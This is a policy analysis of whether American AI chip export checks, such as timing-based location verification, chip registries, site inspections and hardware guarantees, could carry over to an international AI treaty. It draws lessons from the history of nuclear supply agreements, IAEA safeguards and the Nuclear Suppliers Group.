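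Great powers can stop this bargaining by organizing sellers into a cartel with common rules. Gheorghe argues that this is easiest when one power dominates the world, because otherwise several powers have to coordinate, and rivals have reasons to undermine each other. Of the ten states that had built nuclear weapons by 2014, seven did so between 1945 and 1974, when sellers competed with few restrictions. Two more did so between 1975 and 1990, after the suppliers had organized, and one did so later. The timing fits the theory, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and may explain part of the slowdown.

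Gheorghe treats each exporting country as a single seller because firms need their government's approval to export. AI chip exports also need approval, but models whose weights anyone can download do not. Gheorghe also assumes that sellers care most about market share and that the great powers want to limit the spread of the technology. The United States wants both market share and limited spread, since the November 2026 rule lists worldwide adoption of American technology among its aims.

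Gheorghe expects only weak regulation of the market when two great powers are in intense rivalry. The United States still has room to set terms for advanced chips because few producers make them. If a rival offered comparable chips with fewer conditions, the theory predicts that American conditions would loosen too. A later agreement would then start from weaker checks, and buyers would have a better alternative to it.

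Resentment of unequal rules could keep a state out even when the material terms are good. The term *I* in the inequality can include this resentment, as long as the state minds the unfairness enough to give something up over it. Thakur, Boulden and Weiss (2008) described the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states as "nuclear apartheid" and concluded that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had passed its use-by date, though nearly every state has joined it. To the view that India's exclusion would stir up wide opposition among developing countries, Verdier replies that compliance was unusually burdensome for India, as it is for only a handful of other states.

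The membership record supports Verdier, but a state can join an agreement and still block changes to it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Collisions* points out that a treaty regime needs its members' assent to survive and adapt. An AI agreement would need frequent changes, because improving algorithms would soon make any fixed limit on computation outdated. Resentful members could therefore do more damage to it than they have done to the nuclear treaty.

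Unequal terms can also lead a state to withdraw consent it has already given. The United Arab Emirates had accepted a strict American standard for nuclear trade, under which the buyer gives up the right to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. According to Gheorghe, the Emirates announced in 2015 that it no longer felt bound by that standard, after an international deal had left its rival Iran with the right to enrich.

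Finally, a supplier may already provide what a treaty would offer. Suppose the state in the first row of the table can buy the same chips under a bilateral deal, with the same 0.9 chance of continued supply and inspections that reduce the deal's value by only 1. Its outside option is then worth 8 instead of 5, so it would no longer prefer an agreement worth 7. G42 is in a similar position. It can buy American chips without a licence, so an agreement that offered it chips in exchange for inspections would leave it worse off, unless the agreement made supply more certain or the world noticeably safer.

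Nuclear suppliers once faced the problem that buyers could get easier terms by staying outside an agreement. According to Verdier, the Non-Proliferation Treaty at first allowed sales to states outside it if inspectors could check the particular plant supplied, a lighter burden than members bore. The United States and the Soviet Union, which together controlled the supply of nuclear fuel until 1977, ended this advantage by demanding inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. To do the same with chips, the United States would have to withdraw favourable terms from partners who already have them, and other suppliers would have to refrain from offering better ones.

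## Could checks built for export control verify an international agreement?

Treaty inspectors would have more to check than export officials do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and splits verification into three tasks. Inspectors would have to watch known data centres, make sure that new AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) go only to those data centres, and find any hidden chips. Export officials only have to check whether a chip is still where its licence allows.

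### How a chip can show where it is

The leading method of location verification relies on timing. A trusted server at a known place, or landmark, sends the chip a challenge, such as a fresh random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends the result back. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the round trip took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time puts a cap on the distance:

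*d* ≤ ½ × *t* × *v*

Here *d* is the distance, *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so a signal can travel at most 3,000 km in a 10-millisecond round trip, and the chip physically cannot be more than 1,500 km away. If the signal went through optical fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of that speed, the limit falls to about 1,000 km.

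The reply time to one landmark places the chip somewhere inside a circle on the map. If a second landmark gets its reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is also within 200 km of that landmark, so it must be where the two circles overlap. GPS is a poor substitute because its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

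Replies take longer than the formula's minimum because cables bend and networks get busy. The owner can also delay a reply, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away. The method also works only when the chip is running and connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that it gives little information during shipping and storage, and Transformer reports that smugglers usually divert chips in transit.

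The method also does not show what the chip is computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The timing would be the same in both cases.

### What the tests found

In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed the method for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Researchers have since built a basic version for Nvidia's H100.

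*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports the most detailed results. Alpay and Alpay rented chips and timed signals between them and RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world. For an Nvidia B200, 169 devices returned a result, one of which was discarded because it was physically impossible given the device's stated location. The other 168 results placed the chip within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the chip was at most 79 km from it, given the speed of light in fibre.

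Accuracy fell where landmarks were sparse. Alpay and Alpay could place an older chip, the V100, only within 270 km of its declared site. In another test, with just 30 landmarks, the tightest cap on distance was 3,168 km. That ruled out New York and Mumbai for a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia, but not Reykjavik, which is about 3,700 km from Sofia. An error of 270 km is small enough to tell whether a chip is in Brazil or China, but can be too large to tell whether it is in Taiwan or on the Chinese mainland, which are only about 130 km apart at the closest point.

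The landmark must also confirm that the right chip replied. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the secret key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. Alpay and Alpay identified each chip without a key, using tiny, stable differences in how quickly its parts reach its memory. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested a different physical fingerprint on 24 Nvidia H200s. They matched it to the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better of two runs.

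They acknowledge that their fingerprint is not ready for use. They tested it on 24 chips, a small sample when a registry might hold millions, and nobody knows whether the fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by 10 milliseconds, the landmark's distance estimate could be off by 1,000 km.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that timing checks would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared five kinds of location check, including video inspections and mailing chips to an inspector. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only timing and physical inspections met the team's standards for security and accuracy. The team then simulated more than 10 million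 scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any of them. They still recommend physical inspections as a follow-up, because timing has serious limitations.

*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that the research group Epoch AI counts worldwide. The share should rise as foreign cloud companies comply with Nvidia's new requirement to install Fleet Intelligence.

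### Registries, site visits and hidden chips

Timing chips' replies can't show that a chip is missing unless somebody has a list of the chips that should reply. A chip registry provides this list, recording each chip's serial number, owner and expected location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has only a partial registry. Avellar and Grunewald explain that its licence applications and export filings show what companies have shipped over the years, but not what a data centre holds today. The exception was the now-deleted Validated End User framework, which required data centres to keep inventories and report twice a year.

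Even with a complete registry, inspectors would have to account for chips removed because of faults. In one group of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year for this reason. At that rate, a registry of a million chips would lose about 4,500 a year, and inspectors would need some proof that those chips had really failed.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest using a registry for random recalls. The bureau would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to an American embassy or similar office, which would check it and return it. This would spare the owner a visit from inspectors. Recalls would work less well between rivals, since an American company that handed a Blackwell chip to the Chinese embassy might break the export rules.

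Site visits are the most intrusive check but would need little technical change. Inspectors compare serial numbers with a list, look for signs of tampering and confirm that the machines work. Inspectors can still be fooled. A 2026 American indictment alleges that three men connected to the server maker Super Micro staged an inspection with dummy equipment after the real servers had gone to China. Lessons from such cases would be just as useful to an international inspector.

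An export inspector, though, only has to account for the chips on a list, while a treaty inspector must also find out whether the country has unlisted chips. Export control helps much less with that. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. It searched only for large sites, so governments could do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

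Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Those chips would take about three days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, if they ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. A site too small for satellites to find reliably could therefore exceed that limit within a week or two. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous training comes to need less computing power, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other two tasks.

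New chips are easier to track because few companies make them, and only three make the fast memory they need. Export records could help track American designs, but they would not cover chips that China designs and makes for itself, which a treaty with China would have to include.

### Measuring a training run

Only two of the eight treaty proposals include checks by cloud companies on their customers. Avellar and Grunewald give a low effectiveness rating to comparing a customer's stated purpose with its known line of business, and a somewhat higher one to auditing how much computing power a provider has given each customer.

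Those audits could help verify a treaty, because inspectors can use an invoice to calculate the largest training run the rented chips could have completed. At the same 40 per cent of peak speed, 10²⁴ operations take an H100 about 700,000 hours. A customer who rented 500 H100s for 30 days bought 360,000 chip-hours and can't have reached the limit with those chips alone. Inspectors would have to add up what the customer rented elsewhere, so they would need records from every provider. Developers that own their data centres would have no rental invoices to check.

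Scher and Thiergart describe a system of logs. The data centre records what its chips did, inspectors check part of the record, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s can account for 95 per cent of its chip-hours in a 30-day month. The other 5 per cent is 360,000 chip-hours, about half of what a forbidden run needs, so after two months the unexplained hours would be enough for one. A data centre ten times larger, with the same share unexplained, would reach that point in about six days, so the biggest sites would need the most complete records.

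Inspectors could check the logs by re-running a sample of the recorded work and comparing the results. The operator will not want to hand over its code and data, so both sides would need a data centre they trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also suggest slowing the connections between small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions, but could not work efficiently with other groups on a large training run. Slowing the connections requires physical access and monitoring but no access to code.

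*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al., 2026) proposes tapping the cables that carry data in and out of a group of chips. Passive splitters would copy the light in the cables, and a secure facility would check fingerprints of the data against the declared work. Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A system ready for use is further away. The hardware firm Amodo Design judged that most of the engineering is behind schedule or has not started, according to the documentation of *Fides*, an open-source test version of such a tap.

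Export control gives little practice in any of this. Customer checks establish who is using the chips and, at best, how many they are using, but verifying a limit on training also requires evidence of what the chips were used for.

### Chips that enforce rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would build the checks into the AI hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a second processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. A sealed case holds both and wipes their secret keys if anyone tries to open it. The second processor could certify that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number or the code.

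It could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to start a large training run without a valid licence or until several states had approved. Depending on the settings, the chip's owner, one government or a group of governments could change the rules.

Nobody could rely on such a device to verify a treaty until it could resist a determined state. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues warn that early versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules.

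They expected American export controls and demand for better model security to drive much of this technology's development. Their example of an export control was the Diffusion Rule's security standards for some data centres abroad. The United States never enforced those standards, so export control has driven the development less than they hoped.

### What carries over

| What a treaty would have to check | Carries over unchanged | Needs redesign | Missing |
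|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips are where their owners say | Timing method; routines for counting chips | Landmarks, keys and software that all parties can trust | Dense landmarks in many regions; coverage of every maker's chips |
| New chips go to declared sites | Serial numbers and shipping records for American designs | One registry for all makers, with current locations | Monitoring of chip factories, including China's |
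| Nobody has a large hidden stock | Experience in tracing smuggled chips | Intelligence that states can share | A reliable way to find small data centres |
| Training runs stay below a limit | Records of who rented how many chips, and for how long | Totals for each developer across all providers | Trusted logs, re-running, working network taps or flexHEGs |
| The supplier's own data centres follow the rules | Inspection routines, once inspectors are inside | Timing from landmarks that the other side trusts | Consent to foreign inspectors and any practice in hosting them |

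The last row is the weakest, because export control deals with chips that leave the country. US officials could inspect Malaysian data centres for years without learning how to let a Chinese inspector into one in Virginia.

Beijing is about 11,000 km from Virginia, so a landmark in Beijing could at best confirm that a chip in Virginia was somewhere within 11,000 km of Beijing, an area covering more than half of the Earth's surface. China would therefore need landmarks that it trusted in or near the United States, and the United States would need landmarks that it trusted near Chinese data centres.

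### Why other states might not trust the exporter's tools

The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia wrote Fleet Intelligence and that Nvidia's servers time the chips' replies. This suits the Bureau of Industry and Security because it uses the records in its audits and can put legal pressure on Nvidia. An official in Beijing or Jakarta would have to trust that nobody had copied the keys, altered the records or hidden something in the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip.

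Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give reasons why such doubts would be sensible. Chip companies hurry to release products and usually design their security for commercial threats, which are milder than an attack by a state. They also build security features into proprietary systems, which makes the features hard for competitors to adopt. Publishing the design would help but might not be enough, since a skilled designer can hide a weakness even in a published design. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of doing this with two American encryption standards.

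Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states could design the parts together and justify each choice to one another. If they could not work together, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave conflicting results. In their illustration, the second processor might raise the cost of the security from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent.

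Inspectors would need to check production too. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 altered devices into the supply and inspectors randomly tested one device in every 1,000, the chance of catching at least one altered device would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 3,000 altered devices, it would be about 95 per cent.

The objection applies much more strongly to Nvidia's version of location verification than to the method in general. Alpay and Alpay used no key from Nvidia and took their timings from a public network, so anyone can look up the measurements and repeat the calculation. A treaty could use a similar approach with landmarks that several states run. Who should have custody of the landmarks is a political question, but there is no physical reason it has to be the exporter.

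Avellar and Grunewald respond to doubts that export-control checks would carry over to a treaty by treating export control as a test bed. They argue that governments can try the tools now on a narrow problem, get some immediate benefit, and learn what works before a treaty depends on it. This is convincing for practical matters such as how often chips fail to reply, how many false alarms occur, and how much landmarks cost. Aarne and Petrie also expect an international body to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology, so even an imperfect commercial tool would give it a starting point.

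But a check can more easily work against smugglers than against a state. Avellar and Grunewald consider a check useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even when some people get past it. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. An export regime that stopped nine-tenths of them would be a great success. Yet the remaining 45,000, if they were as fast as H100s and were used together, could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in about 16 hours. A good record in export control would therefore be weak evidence that the same tools could enforce a strict limit on training. It would be better evidence that they could enforce an agreement on sharing chips, where a few losses matter less.

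### The dispute over mandatory tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Within three weeks, Nvidia introduced its own tracking requirement. This largely settles whether a company can track cooperative customers, but it is weaker evidence about customers who try to hide.

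A second objection is that any tracking feature could give attackers or the supplier a way into the chip. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, Nvidia said that they contained no backdoors or kill switches and that both were bad ideas. Transformer argues that timing requires no backdoor or kill switch, does not expose the data on the chip and does not reveal its exact position. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that advocates the technology, adds that it would need only a software update, which would create no new weakness in the hardware. This answers the concern about hardware well, but software also has faults, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the landmarks themselves could be attacked.

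The industry also worries that if foreign buyers came to see American chips as surveillance devices, some might turn to Huawei, although Transformer judged in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind. Few buyers can inspect the firmware themselves, so their trust in the supplier matters as much as the engineering.

The security objection becomes stronger once a tool can also stop a chip from working. From timing alone, a hostile supplier learns roughly where the chips are. In Petrie and colleagues' design, a chip might have to install an update every three months or stop running, so whoever controlled the updates could shut down a foreign data centre by withholding them. The design would keep the self-destruct mechanism separate so that nobody could trigger it remotely, but chips that missed an update would still stop running. Buyers would be safer if several states had to agree before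 anyone could withhold an update.

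## How did one supplier's nuclear inspections become international ones?

In the 1960s, the United States began handing the IAEA its rights to inspect foreign reactors. This transfer is the best historical support for the view that one supplier's conditions can help a later agreement.

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their bomb material to a new international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The policy became known as Atoms for Peace, a name that a proposal for AI has adapted as "Chips for Peace". The agency never became the bank that Eisenhower described. Fischer (1997), in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, explains that many members of Congress preferred to supply partners directly, so that they could choose who received American material. (Fischer helped negotiate the agency's statute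 and then worked there for over twenty years, so this is an insider's account.)

### An interim arrangement

The first American supply agreements, in 1955, covered only research reactors and small amounts of low-enriched uranium. From 1956, broader agreements gave American inspectors access at all times to the places and records they needed to account for nuclear material. The United States could also review plant designs and require the buyer to keep records. These rights extended to plutonium from a supplied reactor and to anything the buyer later produced with that plutonium.

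Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that American inspection had been an interim measure (*International Agreements for Cooperation*, 1965). According to the same hearing record, the agreements from 1956 onward included a promise to consult on turning inspection over to an international agency, which did not yet exist. Buyers therefore knew when they signed that the inspectors might change. The American conditions on AI chips contain no such promise.

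### India's objections

Twelve states drafted the IAEA's statute in Washington in early 1956. The United States modelled its safeguards proposals on its own supply agreements, and those proposals became the statute's article on inspection.

India wanted much weaker safeguards. It opposed safeguards on natural uranium because countries with their own uranium would escape them. It also argued that safeguards that followed the material through every generation would permanently bind any country that had once accepted help. Homi Bhabha, the Indian delegate, complained that the draft would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the agency's board, dominate the states the agency helped. Several developing countries likened the safeguards to neo-colonialism. France, which resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb, also had little enthusiasm for safeguards.

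India won a phrase limiting the IAEA's rights to those relevant to each project, but most of the American text survived. Thailand proposed that any state could also ask the IAEA to inspect any of its own nuclear activities, a proposal Fischer considers obviously inspired by the Americans. Some delegates thought this naive because no sensible government would ask to be inspected. The clause obliged no state to accept inspection, and delegates who would probably have fought a general duty to do so let it through. It later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

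### A slow start

When the IAEA opened in 1957, it had no safeguards system and, as Fischer recalled in the agency's bulletin, "nothing to safeguard". The United States made the agency's position worse in 1958 by agreeing to supply reactors to Euratom, the nuclear organization of six Western European countries, and letting Euratom do its own inspections. Sterling Cole, the American who headed the IAEA, protested to Eisenhower, but the administration cared more about tying West Germany to Western Europe.

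The Euratom deal kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. Fischer argues that it also lost the agency Soviet support, because the Soviet Union had wanted inspectors in West Germany more than anywhere else. Without that prospect, the Soviet Union sided with India and other critics of safeguards. The United States may face a similar problem with AI chips if it exempts the partners whose data centres worry China most.

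Japan gave the IAEA its first inspection work by asking it to safeguard a research reactor and its Canadian uranium fuel. The agency's board approved temporary rules in January 1959 by 16 votes to 2. General rules followed in January 1961, despite Indian and Soviet opposition. They covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, which in practice meant mostly research reactors.

In June 1963 the Soviet Union reversed its position on safeguards. Its representative surprised the board by saying that they had always been the agency's most important task. Fischer mentions better relations after the Cuban missile crisis and Soviet regret at having helped China towards a bomb, but considers concern about West Germany the underlying cause.

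### How the transfers worked

The United States and a buyer would jointly ask the IAEA to take over inspection, and all three would sign an agreement. The buyer could still get its fuel directly from the United States. The first such agreement, with Japan, took effect on 1 November 1963, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Safeguards* (1963). It covered two large reactors and eleven smaller reactors and test facilities. In September 1963, Britain promised to do the same for its supplies to Japan, and "The World and Japan" Database (1967) reproduces the resulting agreement.

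By April 1965, 20 of America's partners had agreed to IAEA inspection of their American supplies. Twelve had completed three-party agreements, and five had received their supplies through the IAEA. The other three, Brazil, India and Israel, had agreed in principle.

Every partner except Japan at first objected strenuously to IAEA inspectors. They preferred the American inspectors they knew to officials who might come from hostile states. So buyers do not always find international inspectors easier to accept than the supplier's own.

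The Kennedy administration debated whether to persuade or coerce its partners, and generally preferred persuasion. But many supply agreements were about to expire, and the partners still needed American fuel. Seaborg told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the United States had offered only short renewals while it was trying to convince a country to accept IAEA inspections. The United States gave Israel a ten-year renewal once Israel accepted them.

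India wanted an American power station at Tarapur, and American officials were inclined to settle for India's "sympathetic consideration" of IAEA inspection at a later date. The congressional committee refused to support the project until India accepted IAEA inspection outright. Buyers with better alternatives might well have refused, so the number of transfers is better evidence of American leverage than of trust in the agency.

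### What the agency had to build for itself

The IAEA adopted the American inspection rights almost word for word and used the same basic methods. Inspectors counted the fuel, checked its serial numbers and measured radiation to confirm that it contained enriched uranium. The United States also learned from the IAEA, and by 1965 American inspectors were using its criteria to decide how often to visit a plant.

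The United States could not lend its inspectors to the IAEA, because the agency's board insisted on full-time staff. In 1965 the agency had eleven inspectors from eleven countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Hungary. The board's 1961 rules on inspectors' conduct normally required at least a week's notice of a visit and let a state reject an inspector. The British agreement with Japan in "The World and Japan" Database refers to these rules and to the agency's safeguards system.

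Many states feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets, so the agency promised to keep its findings confidential, even from the supplier. A congressman asked whether the United States would receive complete reports on the reactor it had supplied to Israel. A State Department official replied that this was "not the intention", though the American member of the agency's board would see whatever the board needed. The United States had given up information its own inspectors used to collect. The Commerce Department would lose similar information if an international body took over its checks on AI chips.

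### Inspectors in American reactors

In 1962 the United States invited the IAEA to inspect four American civilian reactors, to test the rules and to show that inspection was tolerable. In 1964 it added Yankee, a power station at Rowe, Massachusetts, that could produce more than 100 kg of plutonium a year. By May 1965 the agency had carried out 23 inspections at the five reactors. Two of the three at Yankee were unannounced, and for the third an Argentine inspector arrived alone one morning.

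Yankee was the largest reactor the agency had inspected by April 1965. Almost all the others were small, and Henry Smyth, the American representative to the IAEA, told Congress that the real test was still to come. In 1967 ten inspectors followed ten tons of Yankee's used fuel through a reprocessing plant in New York State, where the operators separated out the plutonium. Fischer reports that this was the agency's first inspection of such a plant and that less than 0.3 per cent of the material was unaccounted for.

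The agency could not easily have got this practice elsewhere, but there is less evidence that the American offer persuaded anyone. By April 1965 no other country had volunteered a reactor, and Representative William Bates said at the hearing that he would like "a little quid pro quo". The United States also risked little, since it excluded its military plants. Still, it accepted foreign inspectors at home while asking other countries to accept them, and it does not do this under its conditions on AI chips.

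### From supplied goods to whole countries

The transferred inspection rights covered only what the supplier had provided and what the buyer made with it. Israel agreed to IAEA inspection of its small American reactor at Nahal Soreq. Its larger reactor at Dimona, which France had supplied as part of helping Israel develop a bomb, was not covered. AI export checks are limited in the same way because they cover only American chips.

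The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed this gap for its members. Those without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, whatever its source. IAEA staff based the first draft of the new rules on the existing ones, and 48 states then reworked it in committee in eight months.

The states facing inspection won limits on where inspectors could go. Researchers at the Karlsruhe nuclear centre in West Germany had developed ways to track the flow of nuclear material with instruments at a few strategic points. Under the 1971 rules, inspectors on routine visits could go only to such points, although they could ask for more access if they had doubts. The agency gained coverage of whole countries but lost some of the freedom of movement it had on paper under the earlier agreements.

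| Rules | What they covered |
|---|---|
| 1961 | Reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, and their fuel |
| 1964 | Reactors of any size |
| 1965, extended in 1966 and 1968 | Clearer rules for reactors, then reprocessing plants, then fuel factories |
| 1971 | All nuclear material in peaceful use, in treaty members without nuclear weapons |
| 1997 | More information and wider access, in states that accept an additional protocol |

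The last step came after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq, a treaty member inspected under the 1971 rules, had been running a secret weapons programme. The rules gave inspectors good access to material that a state declared but made it hard to look for anything else.

### Suppliers' conditions after the treaty

The treaty also forbade members to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards applied. It did not list the equipment, so a group of exporters began meeting in 1971 under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, published the list in 1974. Members then required IAEA safeguards on any listed export, so exporters no longer had to compete with rivals who read the treaty more loosely.

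In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that its members should require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, not only on the plant supplied. By the end of 1995 this rule affected only India, Israel and Pakistan among likely buyers, according to Fischer, because the others had already accepted such safeguards by treaty. The group exempted India in 2008. The strictest supply condition therefore came after nearly every state had accepted such safeguards, and it mainly denied states outside the treaty better terms than its parties got.

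Earlier conditions may have done more to bring states in. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2020) finds from case studies that nuclear assistance was effective in persuading states to join nonproliferation agreements, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most major suppliers began to require membership of such agreements after India's 1974 nuclear test. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt all joined the treaty partly to obtain Western technology. Egypt later turned to Russia for reactors, and as of 2020 it had not accepted the additional protocol. This is good evidence that access can bring states into an existing agreement, but weaker evidence on whether it helps them create one.

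The IAEA took over inspections, but it never gained control over supply and could not guarantee it. Formally, the agency had supplied Yugoslavia with an American power reactor at Krško. When a 1978 US law required new terms, a Yugoslav delegation went to Vienna to ask the agency for help. The agency's director general raised the matter with the American vice-president, who could not change the law.

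### Would superpower agreement have been enough?

The idea of international safeguards is older than the American supply agreements. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, traces it to a joint declaration by the United States, Britain and Canada in November 1945. If Fischer is right about why the Soviet Union changed its mind in 1963, the supply agreements didn't cause that either.

*Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) explains both the supply and the safeguards by relations between the superpowers. Each superpower led its own group of states. They competed by shaming and outbidding each other, but they also cooperated to create the IAEA. On this view, American supply agreements and international inspections had a common origin, so the agreements need not have caused the inspections.

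The timing gives some support to each side. The board adopted the 1961 rules despite Soviet opposition, and Japan, Canada and the United States were discussing transfers that year. The IAEA could probably have kept inspecting American customers without Soviet help. But the system grew much faster after 1963. The agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states in June 1964 and with 32 in June 1970, when the agreements covered 78 reactors.

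Japan's years of experience with international inspectors did not make it any quicker to accept the treaty's comprehensive safeguards, as a rough comparison with Western Europe shows. Japan had accepted IAEA inspection of its American supplies in 1963, while the Euratom countries had kept the agency out. Yet the comprehensive safeguards took effect in the five Euratom countries without nuclear weapons in February 1977, and in Japan ten months later. Japan had held out for terms as good as the special ones given to Euratom.

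The earlier stage mattered more for the agency itself. The treaty required its first members to start negotiating safeguards agreements within 180 days and to finish within another 18 months. By then the IAEA had rules to adapt and inspectors who had worked in dozens of plants. Fischer thinks this experience did much to prepare the agency. Two superpowers that agreed on a treaty could have created an inspectorate from nothing, but that would almost certainly have taken longer.

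The supply agreements probably explain much of the inspection system's early form and why it was ready in 1970, while agreement between the superpowers better explains its reach. If AI follows the same pattern, American export checks could give a future inspectorate a head start, but they would not by themselves get its inspectors into Chinese or American data centres.

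## What did states refused nuclear supplies do?

Suppliers were most reluctant to sell reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, and enrichment plants, which concentrate the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Both kinds of plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. In the mid-1970s the main exporters began refusing to sell these plants to most buyers.

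### A club of sellers

India's nuclear test in May 1974 embarrassed the United States as well as Canada, because the Canadian reactor that made the plutonium had used American heavy water. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The Non-Proliferation Treaty's export rules did not cover know-how, and France, a major nuclear supplier, had not signed the treaty.

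Kissinger's staff offered him a choice between a large public conference and a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters, and he chose the quiet meeting. Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. A small group was easier to manage, but buyers had no say in it.

French officials foresaw the objection. They feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves and seeming to gang up on states outside the treaty. Kissinger won them over by promising that the group would decide everything by consensus, which gave France a veto. The guidelines of autumn 1975 therefore included only what France would accept. Exporters promised "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology and required IAEA safeguards on listed goods, but a buyer could still keep its other plants closed to inspectors. George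 Vest, an American official who helped found the group, judged that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing a weapon by itself.

The group did not publish the guidelines until 1978. The *Daily Times*, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that many countries have since complained that the group is a cartel of technology owners. Gheorghe also calls it a cartel, but approves because a cartel limits buyers' bargaining power. The treaty affirmed its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, yet a group that included a country outside the treaty was now deciding what those members could buy. Buyers could resent that just as much even if they had no interest in a bomb.

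### India

India had obtained most of what it needed before any supplier refused it. Gheorghe describes how Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy commission, kept each seller worried about the others. Britain supplied the design of India's first research reactor, Canada supplied a larger reactor, and an American firm helped design the plutonium plant. India produced its first plutonium in 1964, ten years before its first nuclear test.

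Canada ended its nuclear cooperation after the test and left a power reactor in Rajasthan unfinished. Indian engineers completed it and then built a series of similar reactors by themselves. Progress was slow, and for decades nuclear power supplied only about 3 per cent of India's electricity. But no foreign supplier had provided the later reactors, so none could demand to inspect them.

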